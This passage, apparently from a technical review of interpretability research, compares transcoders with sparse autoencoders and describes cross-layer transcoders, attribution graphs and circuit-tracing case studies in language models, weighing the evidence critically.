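For their human ratings, Dunefsky and colleagues used an SAE trained on the MLP's input. They shuffled together 50 random latents from a transcoder on layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from the SAE, then rated each latent by looking at the text that activated it most strongly. They didn't check which network a latent came from until they had rated them all. The two networks had similar L0s (44 and 48) and gave the model almost the same loss (3.35 and 3.36).

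| Rating | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable, depends on context | 35 | 22 |
| Interpretable, fires on one token in any context | 6 | 16 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

In total, 41 of the 50 transcoder latents (82%) and 38 of the 50 SAE latents (76%) were interpretable. With samples this small, the difference is too small to mean much. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 points in the SAE's favour to 22 points in the transcoder's. Even if the two networks had equal shares of uninterpretable latents, a split as uneven as 1 and 4 would happen more than a third of the time.

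The difference in single-token latents is less likely to be due to chance. It could arise because an input SAE has to reconstruct everything in the MLP's input, including which token is present, while a transcoder can leave out whatever the MLP doesn't use. But the comparison covered only one pair of networks on one layer.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found a clearer difference with many more latents. The EleutherAI team trained TopK SAEs and skip transcoders on four models with up to 2 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote a description of each latent from 40 passages, then used it to judge 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 that don't. The detection score measures how well the Llama model judges whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. The fuzzing score measures how well it judges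 whether the latent fires on highlighted tokens. Guessing would score 50% on either test.

| Model | Active latents | Detection, SAE | Detection, skip | Fuzzing, SAE | Fuzzing, skip | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 70.2% | 80.9% | 74.6% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 67.2% | 81.1% | 71.8% | 86.9% | 0.79% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 72.7% | 83.8% | 78.4% | 89.5% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
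| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 71.7% | 79.4% | 77.2% | 85.7% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 75.8% | 79.6% | 80.5% | 84.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

Each detection or fuzzing score covers about 500 latents, so chance is unlikely to explain the gaps. Descriptions of transcoder latents also stayed accurate at weaker activations, while descriptions of SAE latents got worse faster. Plain transcoders, which the team trained only on Pythia-160M, scored nearly as well as skip transcoders, so the linear path isn't the main reason for the advantage over SAEs.

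However, all of these SAEs were trained on MLP outputs. Transcoders might score higher because of how they are trained, or because an MLP's input is easier to describe than its output. The human ratings, which used an input SAE, differed only slightly, which gives some support to the second explanation. Running the same automated scoring on input SAEs would help to separate the two. The gap in automated scores was also smallest in the largest model, at about 4 points, compared with 8 to 15 in the others.

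Another problem is that a low score can come from a bad description of a clear latent. EleutherAI's *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) therefore presents two tests that need no written description. In intruder detection, a person or a language model tries to pick out the one passage in a group that doesn't activate the latent. The other test, which is faster, uses a small embedding model to turn passages into vectors and check whether those that activate the latent resemble each other.

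People and language models mostly agreed about which latents were clear, with a correlation of 0.84 between their intruder scores. The language model's intruder scores had a correlation of 0.74 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores. These correlations make the fuzzing results above more credible, but the SAE's location is still a problem. Intruder scores, like other scores based on when a latent fires, also don't measure whether the model uses the latent.

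Paulo and colleagues also ran part of SAEBench, with mixed results. Its sparse probing test measures how well a few latents can classify text, for example by language or sentiment. Skip transcoders did better than SAEs in five of the six Pythia-160M layers, but SAEs did better in all three Gemma 2 2B layers where both had scores. In Llama 3.2 1B, skip transcoders did better in four layers and SAEs in three.

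Another SAEBench test measures feature absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one. For example, a latent for words starting with "L" may fail to fire on "lion" because a latent for "lion" fires instead. Lower scores are better. In Llama's first layer, the SAE scored 80.7 and the skip transcoder 4.7, but in layer 14 the SAE scored 0.1 and the skip transcoder 52.0. The results vary too much between layers to favour either method.

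### The effect on the model's loss

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and output SAEs on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, using 60 million tokens for each and a range of sparsity penalties. They then measured the model's loss on 3.2 million tokens with each transcoder or SAE in place. At the same L0, the transcoders gave a loss as low as the SAEs did, or lower, in all three models. The gap seemed to grow with model size.

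This comparison may have favoured transcoders. The team had limited compute, so they tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used the same rate for SAEs. They acknowledge that SAEs with better settings might have outperformed the transcoders.

Plain transcoders did less well in the experiments of Paulo and colleagues, who trained on 8 billion tokens. In Pythia-160M, they raised the loss by more than SAEs did in five of the six layers, and by the same amount in the other. In the main comparison, with 32 active latents, the loss rose by 1.23% with the transcoder and 1.10% with the SAE. With 64, it rose by 1.46% and 0.79%. The transcoder should have done better with more active latents but did worse, so something may have gone wrong in training.

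Skip transcoders increased loss less than SAEs did in every model. But this doesn't show that their latents are better, because the linear path produces part of the output. Adding a linear path to an SAE wouldn't make the comparison fairer. An SAE's input is also its target, so the linear path could copy the input and make the latents unnecessary.

In Gemma 2 2B, the SAEs were also a weak baseline. They explained only 17 to 22% of the variance in the MLP's output, depending on the layer, while the skip transcoders explained 67 to 82%. In Pythia-160M, the SAEs explained at least 76%.

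Researchers can now make the same comparison on larger models. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Adding a linear path to the transcoders lowered their reconstruction error at the same L0. But the team reports interpretability scores only for SAEs on the residual stream, so the scores don't show whether transcoder latents are easier to describe. They also warn that researchers don't agree on a reliable way to measure SAE quality. The team is unlikely to settle the question, since Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority.

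*DifFRACT* (2026) provides similar evidence from an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell], which has separate streams for image and text. It compares transcoders with output SAEs on both streams at an early, a middle and a late block, using the same architecture and training setup for both methods. In all six cases, the transcoders' reconstruction error at a given L0 was similar to the SAEs' or slightly lower. This supports the view that transcoders give up little accuracy, although this comparison measures error in the MLP's output rather than in the finished image.

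### Identifying latents without reading the text

The main reason for using transcoders is that their connections should show how a latent works, but loss and description scores don't test this. Dunefsky and colleagues tested it with nine blind case studies on random latents from layer 8 of GPT-2 small, counting layers from zero. They could use activations, connections and de-embeddings, but they couldn't read the input passages until they had made a guess, which they then checked against the text. Reading the passages first might have led them to notice only the connections that fit what they expected.

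In one study, they traced a latent that was strongly active at token 37 of a passage.

1. At the same token, two first-layer latents contributed strongly. Their top de-embeddings were semicolons.
2. One token earlier, they found a latent for years such as 1973.
3. Two tokens earlier, they found a latent whose strongest fixed connections came from first-layer latents for surnames.
4. Six tokens earlier, they found a latent for an opening bracket.

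A second passage gave a similar pattern, along with a latent for words like "Springer" and "Neuroscience". The team correctly guessed that the latent under study fires on semicolons in academic citations, such as the one in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)" from the first passage.

The table gives all nine results, with the team's own verdicts.

| Guess | What the latent fires on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
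| Semicolons in academic citations | Same as the guess | Success |
| The word "All" | Same as the guess | Success |
| Phrases like "said in an interview" | Same as the guess | Success |
| "Though" or "although" at the start of a clause | Same as the guess | Success |
| Mostly unclear, sometimes Cyrillic text | Same as the guess | Success |
| Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
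| Not offering or providing something, perhaps in legal text | Not offering or providing something, in any text | Mostly a success |
| Phrases like "with a total estimated" | A less specific pattern in the nearby text | Failure |
| Biology as a subject of study | Scientific subjects in general | Failure |

First-layer latents often stand for single tokens, so knowing which ones are active can reveal much of the passage. The team therefore avoided using the activity of first-layer latents in seven of the nine studies. Four of those seven succeeded, though one of the four was of the latent with no clear meaning.

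These studies show that transcoder connections contain useful information about when a latent fires. The team didn't try the same exercise with SAEs, so the results don't show that transcoders are better for this purpose.

Follow-up tests also showed that the transcoders missed part of GPT-2's computation. The "caught" latent had an activation of 20.0 on "He was caught" but only 0.8 on "He caught the ball". When the team replaced all the earlier MLPs with transcoders, the activations were 16.5 and 9.0. GPT-2's own MLPs helped distinguish the two uses of "caught", and the transcoders lost most of this distinction. The same replacement weakened the citation latent, whose activation fell from about 12 to 5.

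### The "greater-than" circuit

Dunefsky and colleagues also studied how GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where it tends to predict a number above 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found in 2023 that the MLP in layer 10 is important for this behaviour, and had studied its neurons.

The team first traced the circuit on a single prompt. The most important paths went through latents in the layer 10 transcoder. These latents received information from earlier latents through one attention head in layer 9, which agreed with the earlier work.

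They then ran all 100 prompts from 1700 to 1799 and looked at the layer 10 latents whose activations varied most. On these prompts, the strongest contributions through the attention head came from first-layer latents for two-digit numbers. Two-digit numbers also appeared among the top de-embeddings of the first-layer latents with the strongest fixed connections. The fixed connections don't depend on the prompts, and GPT-2's vocabulary has over 50,000 tokens but only 100 two-digit numbers, so this match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

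Finally, the team measured how each layer 10 latent directly changes the logits for the next number. The three latents that varied most each responded to starting years in a certain range, raising the logits of later years and lowering those of earlier ones. This suggests a simple explanation of the MLP, in which a few latents each cover part of the century and together favour years after the starting year. The earlier study had explained the MLP similarly in terms of neurons, which raise or lower the logits of certain years depending on the starting year and together roughly compute "greater than". The transcoder may have the advantage of needing fewer units.

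To see whether latents describe the circuit more compactly than neurons, the team ranked the layer 10 latents by how much their activations varied across the prompts, and did the same for the MLP's neurons. They kept only the top $k$ of each and set the others to zero. They measured performance as

$$\sum_{y' > y} p_{y'} - \sum_{y' \le y} p_{y'} ,$$

where $y$ is the starting year and $p_{y'}$ is the probability of the number $y'$, counting only two-digit numbers. If the model gives a total probability of 0.9 to later years and 0.1 to the rest, the score is 0.8.

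With fewer than 24 units, the latents did better than the neurons. Adding the 24th latent made performance drop sharply. Without that latent, a handful of latents recovered most of the original model's performance, and it took many more neurons to match them. Even the full transcoder performed worse than the real MLP.

The 24th latent raised the logits of all the years about equally. The team suggests that this might be why it did harm, but adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so this can't be the whole explanation. The latent may have acted through the last layer or through layer normalisation. Leaving the latent out after seeing the results makes the transcoder look somewhat better than it would in a fair test.

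This case study is good evidence that a few transcoder latents can describe the circuit more simply than neurons can, but it doesn't compare them with SAE latents. It is only weak evidence that GPT-2 uses these ranges of years, because the team deleted latents from the transcoder and not from the original MLP.

### A circuit in a model of cells

Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025), in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, applied the same method to biology. They used C2S, a version of Pythia-410M that predicts a cell's type from a list of its genes ordered by activity. They trained a transcoder for each of its MLPs on heart cell data.

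Replacing all the MLPs with transcoders raised the loss from 2.48 to 4.63. Removing the MLPs raised it to 12.67, so the transcoders recovered about 79% of the difference. But a rise of 2.15 is still very large, because it means the geometric mean of the probability the model assigned to the correct token fell by a factor of more than eight.

The team judged that 7 of 20 random latents from layer 12 consistently matched a particular gene or gene family. Most of the others responded to a fragment shared by several gene names. For example, one fired on "AM" in both LAMC1 and LAMTOR4. These latents seem to follow how the model splits gene names into tokens more than what the genes do.

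The team then traced a circuit for a cell that the model correctly identified as endothelial, the type that lines blood vessels. Among the latents for gene names, some of the most active were for VWF, PTPRB and SPARCL1, all closely associated with endothelial cells. This is plausible, but all three genes were in the prompt, with VWF second on the list. The circuit was also large, and many of its latents responded to parts of the prompt that weren't gene names. Hosokawa and colleagues picked out the biologically meaningful part by hand and didn't compare the transcoders with SAEs.

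### Recovering known neurons

To test whether latents match the units a model computes with, researchers need a model whose units they know. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained such a model on simple children's stories. It has five layers, and each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the 8 most active on each token. This makes the neurons much easier to describe. In an automated test where guessing scores 50%, its neurons scored 87%, compared with 61% for the neurons of an ordinary model with the same loss.

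The team trained an SAE on the output of the middle layer's MLP and a transcoder on the same MLP, each with 8,192 latents and 8 active at a time. For each neuron in the MLP, they found the latent whose decoder direction was closest to the neuron's output weights. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. Random directions would score about 0.23, so both methods matched the neurons better than chance, but neither recovered them exactly. The transcoder's reconstruction error was also lower, at 0.01 compared with 0.038.

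The SAE could have represented the correct features, because every output of this MLP is a sum of 8 fixed directions with nonnegative weights, which is the kind of structure an SAE assumes. Korznikov and colleagues think the SAE instead found other directions that happen to reconstruct the outputs well.

This is the most direct evidence that transcoders find features of the model better than SAEs do. However, this MLP has almost the same form as a transcoder. The transcoder receives the input that determines which neurons are active, and it can select them in the same way as the MLP. The SAE must infer which 8 of 8,192 neurons were active from an output of only 256 numbers. The team repeated the comparison with 4 or 16 active latents and with two other ways of selecting them. The transcoder did better every time, but in every version it was a wide, sparse network trained to imitate another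 wide, sparse network.

In an ordinary MLP, many neurons are active at once, so there may be no short list of units for a transcoder to find. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many latents in public transcoders for ordinary models didn't match the real MLP's derivatives. A harder test would be to recover the original sparse neurons from an ordinary MLP that computes nearly the same function. Korznikov and colleagues trained a suitable MLP to study polysemanticity. Each of its 1,024 neurons mainly combines about 150 of the sparse neurons.

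## Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

When each MLP has its own transcoder, a circuit can contain the same feature many times. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one circuit in an 18-layer model had a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) replaced such chains with single latents that write to many layers, then used these latents to draw a graph of how a model reaches its answer on one prompt.

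The repetition occurs partly because the residual stream in many models grows exponentially from layer to layer. Because layer normalisation rescales the stream, a feature that an early MLP writes once becomes weaker in later layers. Later MLPs have to write it again to keep it readable.

Suppose three MLPs in a row write the Copenhagen direction with strengths 1, 2 and 4. Three separate transcoders need one latent each, and in the circuit the first latent activates the second, which activates the third. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can use a single latent that reads the residual stream at the first layer and writes the direction to the three MLP outputs with strengths 1, 2 and 4.

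### Equations and cost

Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream that the MLP in layer $\ell$ reads, and let $y^\ell$ be that MLP's output. A CLT computes

$$z^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_e^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_d^{k \to \ell} z^k .$$

JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Each latent has one encoder vector, and it has a decoder vector for its own layer and for every later layer. Training minimises

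$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat y^\ell - y^\ell \rVert_2^2 + \phi \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\, \lVert d_i^\ell \rVert\, z_i^\ell\right),$$

where $d_i^\ell$ is all of a latent's decoder vectors joined end to end and $c$ is a constant.

The tanh function rises steadily for small values and then levels off at 1, so the penalty is close to a count of the active latents. A CLT could also represent the Copenhagen example with three latents, one per layer. If every latent is strong enough to reach the flat part of the curve, the penalty is about $3\phi$ for three latents and about $\phi$ for one. Training therefore favours the single latent if it reconstructs the outputs equally well.

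A CLT for a model with $L$ MLPs has $L$ encoder matrices and $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices. The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs, so its CLT has 17 encoders and 153 decoders, while a set of per-layer transcoders has 17 of each. With the same number of latents, the CLT has five times as many weights.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million latents on this model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model averaged 88 active latents per token, with a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, the figures were 235 latents and 21.7%. The team estimates that training a CLT with 2 million latents on Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and that training one with 5 million latents on Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours.

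### Replacing every MLP

The replacement model uses the CLT's outputs in place of all the MLPs and leaves attention unchanged. Errors from early layers change the inputs to later layers, so errors can accumulate.

With the largest CLT, the replacement model's most likely next token matched that of the original 18-layer model on 50% of test prompts. The team tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which removed the easy cases. Agreement rose with the number of latents and was higher for CLTs than for per-layer transcoders with the same total number. CLTs also outperformed a baseline that kept the MLP's own neurons but set all those below a threshold to zero.

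Agreement depends heavily on the test text. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* reports 98.7% agreement for per-layer transcoders in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but it measured this on prompts written for its own memory tasks, so we can't use the two results to judge which kind of transcoder is better.

### An exact match on one prompt

A replacement model that is wrong half the time cannot reliably explain any particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study, with two changes.

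1. They run the original model on the prompt, save its attention patterns and the numbers that layer normalisation divides by, and hold these constant.
2. At every layer and token, they add the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's output.

The local replacement model now has exactly the same activations and logits as the original. This would be true for any CLT, so it isn't evidence that the two models use the same mechanism. Even a CLT that always output zero would give an exact match, because the error terms would then contain every MLP's entire output.

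Suppose an MLP computes $x^2$ and its replacement computes $5x$. On a prompt where $x = 3$, the outputs are 9 and 15, so the error term is $-6$ and the corrected replacement returns 9. If $x$ rises to 4 and the error term stays fixed, the MLP returns 16 but the corrected replacement returns $20 - 6 = 14$. Because the two can agree on one prompt and still respond differently to a change, a researcher testing for a shared mechanism has to change something in the original model and compare the result with the replacement's prediction.

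### Building and pruning the graph

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model on one prompt. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active latents, the error terms and the logits of likely next tokens. The edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell = \ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} (d_s^{\,\ell})^\top J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, e_t ,$$

where $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is what $s$ writes at layer $\ell$ and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$. The matrix $J$ covers every route from one to the other through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, without passing through another MLP. This is the attribution for per-layer transcoders, summed over all the layers where the source writes. Because the team has frozen everything else that is nonlinear, the edges into a latent add up to its input.

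Even a short prompt can give millions of edges. To find the important ones, the team takes the absolute value of each edge and divides by the total going into the same node, which gives a matrix $N$ of shares. The influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I .$$

For example, suppose an output logit receives 3 from latent P and $-1$ from latent Q, so their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. Half of P's input comes from a token embedding and half from an error node, while all of Q's comes from the embedding. The embedding's influence on the output is $0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.625$, and the error node's is 0.375.

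By default, the team keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then, among the remaining edges, those that account for about 98% of the influence. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers manually group latents with similar roles into "supernodes".

Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on errors. The replacement score is the share of influence that starts at token embeddings instead of error nodes. In the example, it is 0.625. The completeness score is the share of the input to influential nodes that comes directly from anything other than an error node. It is more lenient because it doesn't trace that input further back.

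### Comparison with per-layer transcoders and neurons

The table gives scores for CLTs and per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million latents, on the 18-layer model. Each row comes from a single example prompt.

| Measure | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length, on an analogy about capitals | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness, on a sentence from a patent office letter | 0.80 | 0.78 |
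| Replacement score, on the same sentence | 0.61 | 0.37 |

CLTs also scored better on average over a set of 260 prompts, and switching from per-layer transcoders to CLTs improved the scores more than any other change the team tried. The gap is larger for the replacement score than for completeness, probably because a long path has more places for an error to enter.

These comparisons match the number of latents but not the number of weights. With the same training compute, CLTs did better on some measures and about as well on others. The shorter paths are partly a result of the CLT design, and they help only if the steps they skip weren't real steps in the model.

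Neurons above a threshold did worst on all these measures, but the measures don't test how well a method reproduces the MLP's derivatives. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines this for six public transcoders for Gemma 3 models. In late layers, a sparse set of neurons matched the real MLP's Jacobian better than the transcoder did, by 0.1 to 0.2 in cosine similarity.

### From Dallas to Austin

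Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

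The graph contained both routes. Latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which activated a group that promotes the word "Austin". Latents for "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals in general, which also helped activate the "Austin" group. The graph also had direct edges from Dallas to Austin.

The team labelled and grouped the latents, then tested the graph on the original model by setting one group at a time to a negative multiple of its normal activation.

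- Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "Austin" groups but hardly affected the general group for capitals. The model named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the general group for capitals and the "Austin" group but left Texas largely unchanged.
- Suppressing the general group for capitals made the model continue with something other than a capital.

In the most convincing test, they suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping in latents for places that weren't US states also worked in some cases, though it could require a stronger intervention.

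Some of these effects were bound to occur given how the interventions work. A cross-layer latent writes to many layers, so the researcher picks a range of layers, calculates the altered MLP outputs for the whole range in advance, and holds them fixed. The rest of the model runs normally, except that the attention patterns stay frozen. Any latent that reads from within the range must change by the amount its direct edge predicts. If A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word, then suppressing A can weaken B automatically, so the real test is whether C and the word also change.

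The fall in the Texas latents is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is still strong evidence that the model uses a representation of the state. Setting a latent to zero is often not enough to change the answer, so researchers usually have to set it to a negative value. Ameisen and colleagues also typically chose the range of layers with the largest effect. The tests confirm the direction of the effects but not their size.

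### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic allows more precise predictions because researchers can test a latent on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see when it fires. On "calc: 36+59=", Haiku's graph has one path for the rough size of the answer and another for its last digit. The second path depends on "lookup table" latents that fire when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promote answers ending in 5.

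The lookup step has a mathematical explanation. A latent's input is a sum of contributions from the two numbers, so if $f(a, b)$ is its input for $a + b$, then

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4) .$$

If a latent fires when its input is positive, and it fires for both $1+4$ and $2+3$, it must also fire for $1+3$ or $2+4$. It therefore can't detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, so some intermediate latents have to detect particular pairs first.

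Suppressing the latents for "ends in 6" changed Haiku's answer from 95 to 98, as we would expect if the model kept the tens digit and computed the last digit from $9 + 9$. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, because $6 + 6 = 12$, but the model answered 91. So the two paths are largely separate, as in the graph, but the graph doesn't reliably predict the exact answer after an intervention.

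### Testing many connections at once

Chosen examples could be unusually good, so Ameisen and colleagues also tested the 18-layer model's graphs more systematically. On 20 prompts, they removed each latent in turn and measured the effect on later latents. The rank correlation between influence in the graph and measured effect was 0.72. This may somewhat overstate the agreement, because the interventions covered three layers and direct effects within that range agree almost automatically.

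In another test, the team made the same change to an early layer in the whole local replacement model and in the original model, then compared how the later activations changed. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the squared difference between them was about 40% of the size of the original model's response. The responses diverged considerably more over the following layers, especially in size.

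CLTs had no clear advantage here over per-layer transcoders, which gave similar directions and had a smaller error one layer after the change, though their errors grew slightly faster after that. Larger dictionaries were slightly less faithful than smaller ones, even though they reconstructed the MLP outputs better. So better reconstruction or next-token agreement doesn't guarantee a more accurate account of the mechanism.

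### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. They also expect that CLTs won't be the best way to describe models in the long term.

Frozen attention is one of the main problems with attribution graphs. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that attention selected that word because it came after "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise traced the answer "B" to a latent on the correct option, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

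Error nodes can hide a computation. When a user asked for malware in scrambled capital letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the team couldn't trace why the model refused. Graphs also leave out inactive latents, even when their inactivity is part of the explanation. In Haiku, latents for "can't answer this" are active by default, and latents for familiar names switch them off. Explaining why Haiku answers a question about a famous person therefore requires explaining why the "can't answer this" latents are inactive.

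The latents are often narrower than the concepts researchers care about. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent active on all twelve. Supernodes partly make up for this splitting, but grouping latents by hand is slow and subjective. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate much of this work.

It has also been hard to go from one prompt to a general wiring diagram. For a CLT, the fixed connection between two latents is

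$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big) \cdot e_t .$$

Even among the largest one in a million of these connections, many join latents that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this interference by multiplying $V_{st}$ by $\mathbb E[z_s z_t] / \mathbb E[z_t]$, which is large when the two latents are active together. The remaining connections are easier to interpret. But this weighting also removes an important connection when one latent always switches another off, because the two are never active together.

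### Open tools and replications

Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two members of Anthropic's fellowship programme, developed *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that computes and displays attribution graphs and lets researchers test them by setting latents to new values. It first supported per-layer transcoders for small Gemma and Llama models and later added CLTs. The website Neuronpedia runs it for people without their own hardware, and users had made over 7,000 graphs there by August 2025.

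That month, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published a survey of circuit research with co-authors from EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. EleutherAI had released a separate library and Goodfire had built its own version. The replications found many of the same kinds of mechanisms in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, a similar prompt about Dallas activated Texas latents and then "say Austin" latents, alongside a direct shortcut. This shows that the method works outside Anthropic's models, though several of the survey's contributors had also worked on the original papers.

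Goodfire got more mixed results when it used CLTs to study how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Some latents fired only for starting years near 11 and, as expected, promoted larger numbers. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. The explanation based on these narrow latents also differed somewhat from the one in the earlier study of neurons. Goodfire notes that comparing graphs for many starting years might reveal a more general rule.

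The survey also raises a doubt about the addition example, in which attribution graphs show a collection of lookup tables. Other research suggests that language models instead place numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. The survey proposes that transcoders may "shatter" smooth structures like the helix into separate pieces, because training rewards them for preserving information but not geometry. A transcoder could then match the model's output on every sum without revealing the general method for addition.

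### Adding attention to the graph

Researchers could fill this gap by dividing attention scores among pairs of latents, as Ge and colleagues did. Ameisen and colleagues point out two difficulties with using this method in attribution graphs. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of latents, and the important behaviour may be spread over several heads, so no single head explains it.

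A later extension includes attention computations. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training CLTs and building attribution graphs, cites it as "Tracing attention computation through feature interactions". At the time of the Neuronpedia survey, nobody had reproduced the extension on an open model.

### Is the cross-layer form worth the cost?

The survey includes a fairer comparison of CLTs and per-layer transcoders than the original one. Lindsey and colleagues gave the per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 four times as many latents, so that both kinds had about the same number of weights. CLTs still had higher replacement scores at most levels of sparsity, and the same was true in Llama 3.2 1B, but they describe the per-layer results as "not dramatically worse".

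Alternatives to CLTs that use fewer resources gave mixed results. Skip transcoders reconstructed MLP outputs better than plain per-layer transcoders did, but in GPT-2 this didn't improve the replacement score. Their linear path may also pass on errors from earlier layers. In Llama, skip transcoders helped overall, though less than switching to a CLT. Incremental CLTs share decoders between layers to save memory, but they matched ordinary CLTs only with an added linear path.

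They also tried Karvonen's finetuning on skip transcoders for GPT-2. The replacement model's output then matched GPT-2's more closely, with KL divergence falling from 0.33 to 0.20, but the graph didn't become more complete, as the replacement score fell slightly from 0.723 to 0.705.

In images, the difference may be smaller still. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) finds that a vision transformer has very similar accuracy whichever kind replaces its MLPs. CLTs did as well or slightly better when they replaced only the token that summarises the image. Both kinds did badly when they replaced every layer at every position. The paper still uses CLTs for the rest of its analysis because they directly show what each layer contributes to later ones.

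Many later projects use per-layer transcoders anyway. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses them to build attribution graphs for Gemma 3 4B with images as input, and *DifFRACT* does the same for image generators. CLTs need a lot of memory, and researchers have to train all the layers together, while they can train per-layer transcoders a few layers at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents the CLT version as the main example of circuit tracing with a replacement model.

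It is also unclear what a CLT's long-range connections correspond to in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these connections might capture a roughly linear part of later MLPs that passes features along. But a skip transcoder can represent that part too, so the suggestion doesn't explain why skip transcoders produce less complete graphs.

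## How a transcoder can match outputs with a different mechanism

A transcoder's training loss compares its output with the MLP's output on a sample of text, but not the steps that produce them. If several sparse networks give almost the same outputs on that text, training favours the one with the lowest sparsity penalty. That network may work differently from the MLP and may give different outputs on other text.

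Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that SAEs carry less of this risk because they only describe what an activation contains. A transcoder also implies a claim about how the MLP computes its output, and that claim can be false even if every latent has a clear meaning. A set of transcoders has to match the original model after every MLP, which limits how wrong the claim can be. Olah compares this to sorting, where two programs whose memory has to agree after every step are probably running the same algorithm.

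### A latent for one common input

Suppose an MLP uses two neurons to copy two numbers between 0 and 1, so $y_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $y_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2)$. In most of the training data only one of the numbers is above zero, but the input $(1, 1)$ is also very common. A transcoder could use one latent per number, just as the MLP uses one neuron per number. Both latents would then have strength 1 on $(1, 1)$, for a penalty of $2\phi$.

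It could also use these three latents:

| Latent | Activation | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| A | $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| B | $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - 2x_1)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| C | $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ |

Only C is active on the common input. Its output has length 1.41, so the penalty is $1.41\phi$. When only one number is above zero, A or B copies it and C stays off. The three latents therefore give exactly the right output on all the training data with a lower penalty, but they can be wrong on other inputs.

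| Input | MLP | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ |
| $(0.8, 0)$ | $(0.8, 0)$ | $(0.8, 0)$ |
| $(0.8, 1)$ | $(0.8, 1)$ | $(0.8, 0.8)$ |
| $(0.5, 0.5)$ | $(0.5, 0.5)$ | $(0, 0)$ |

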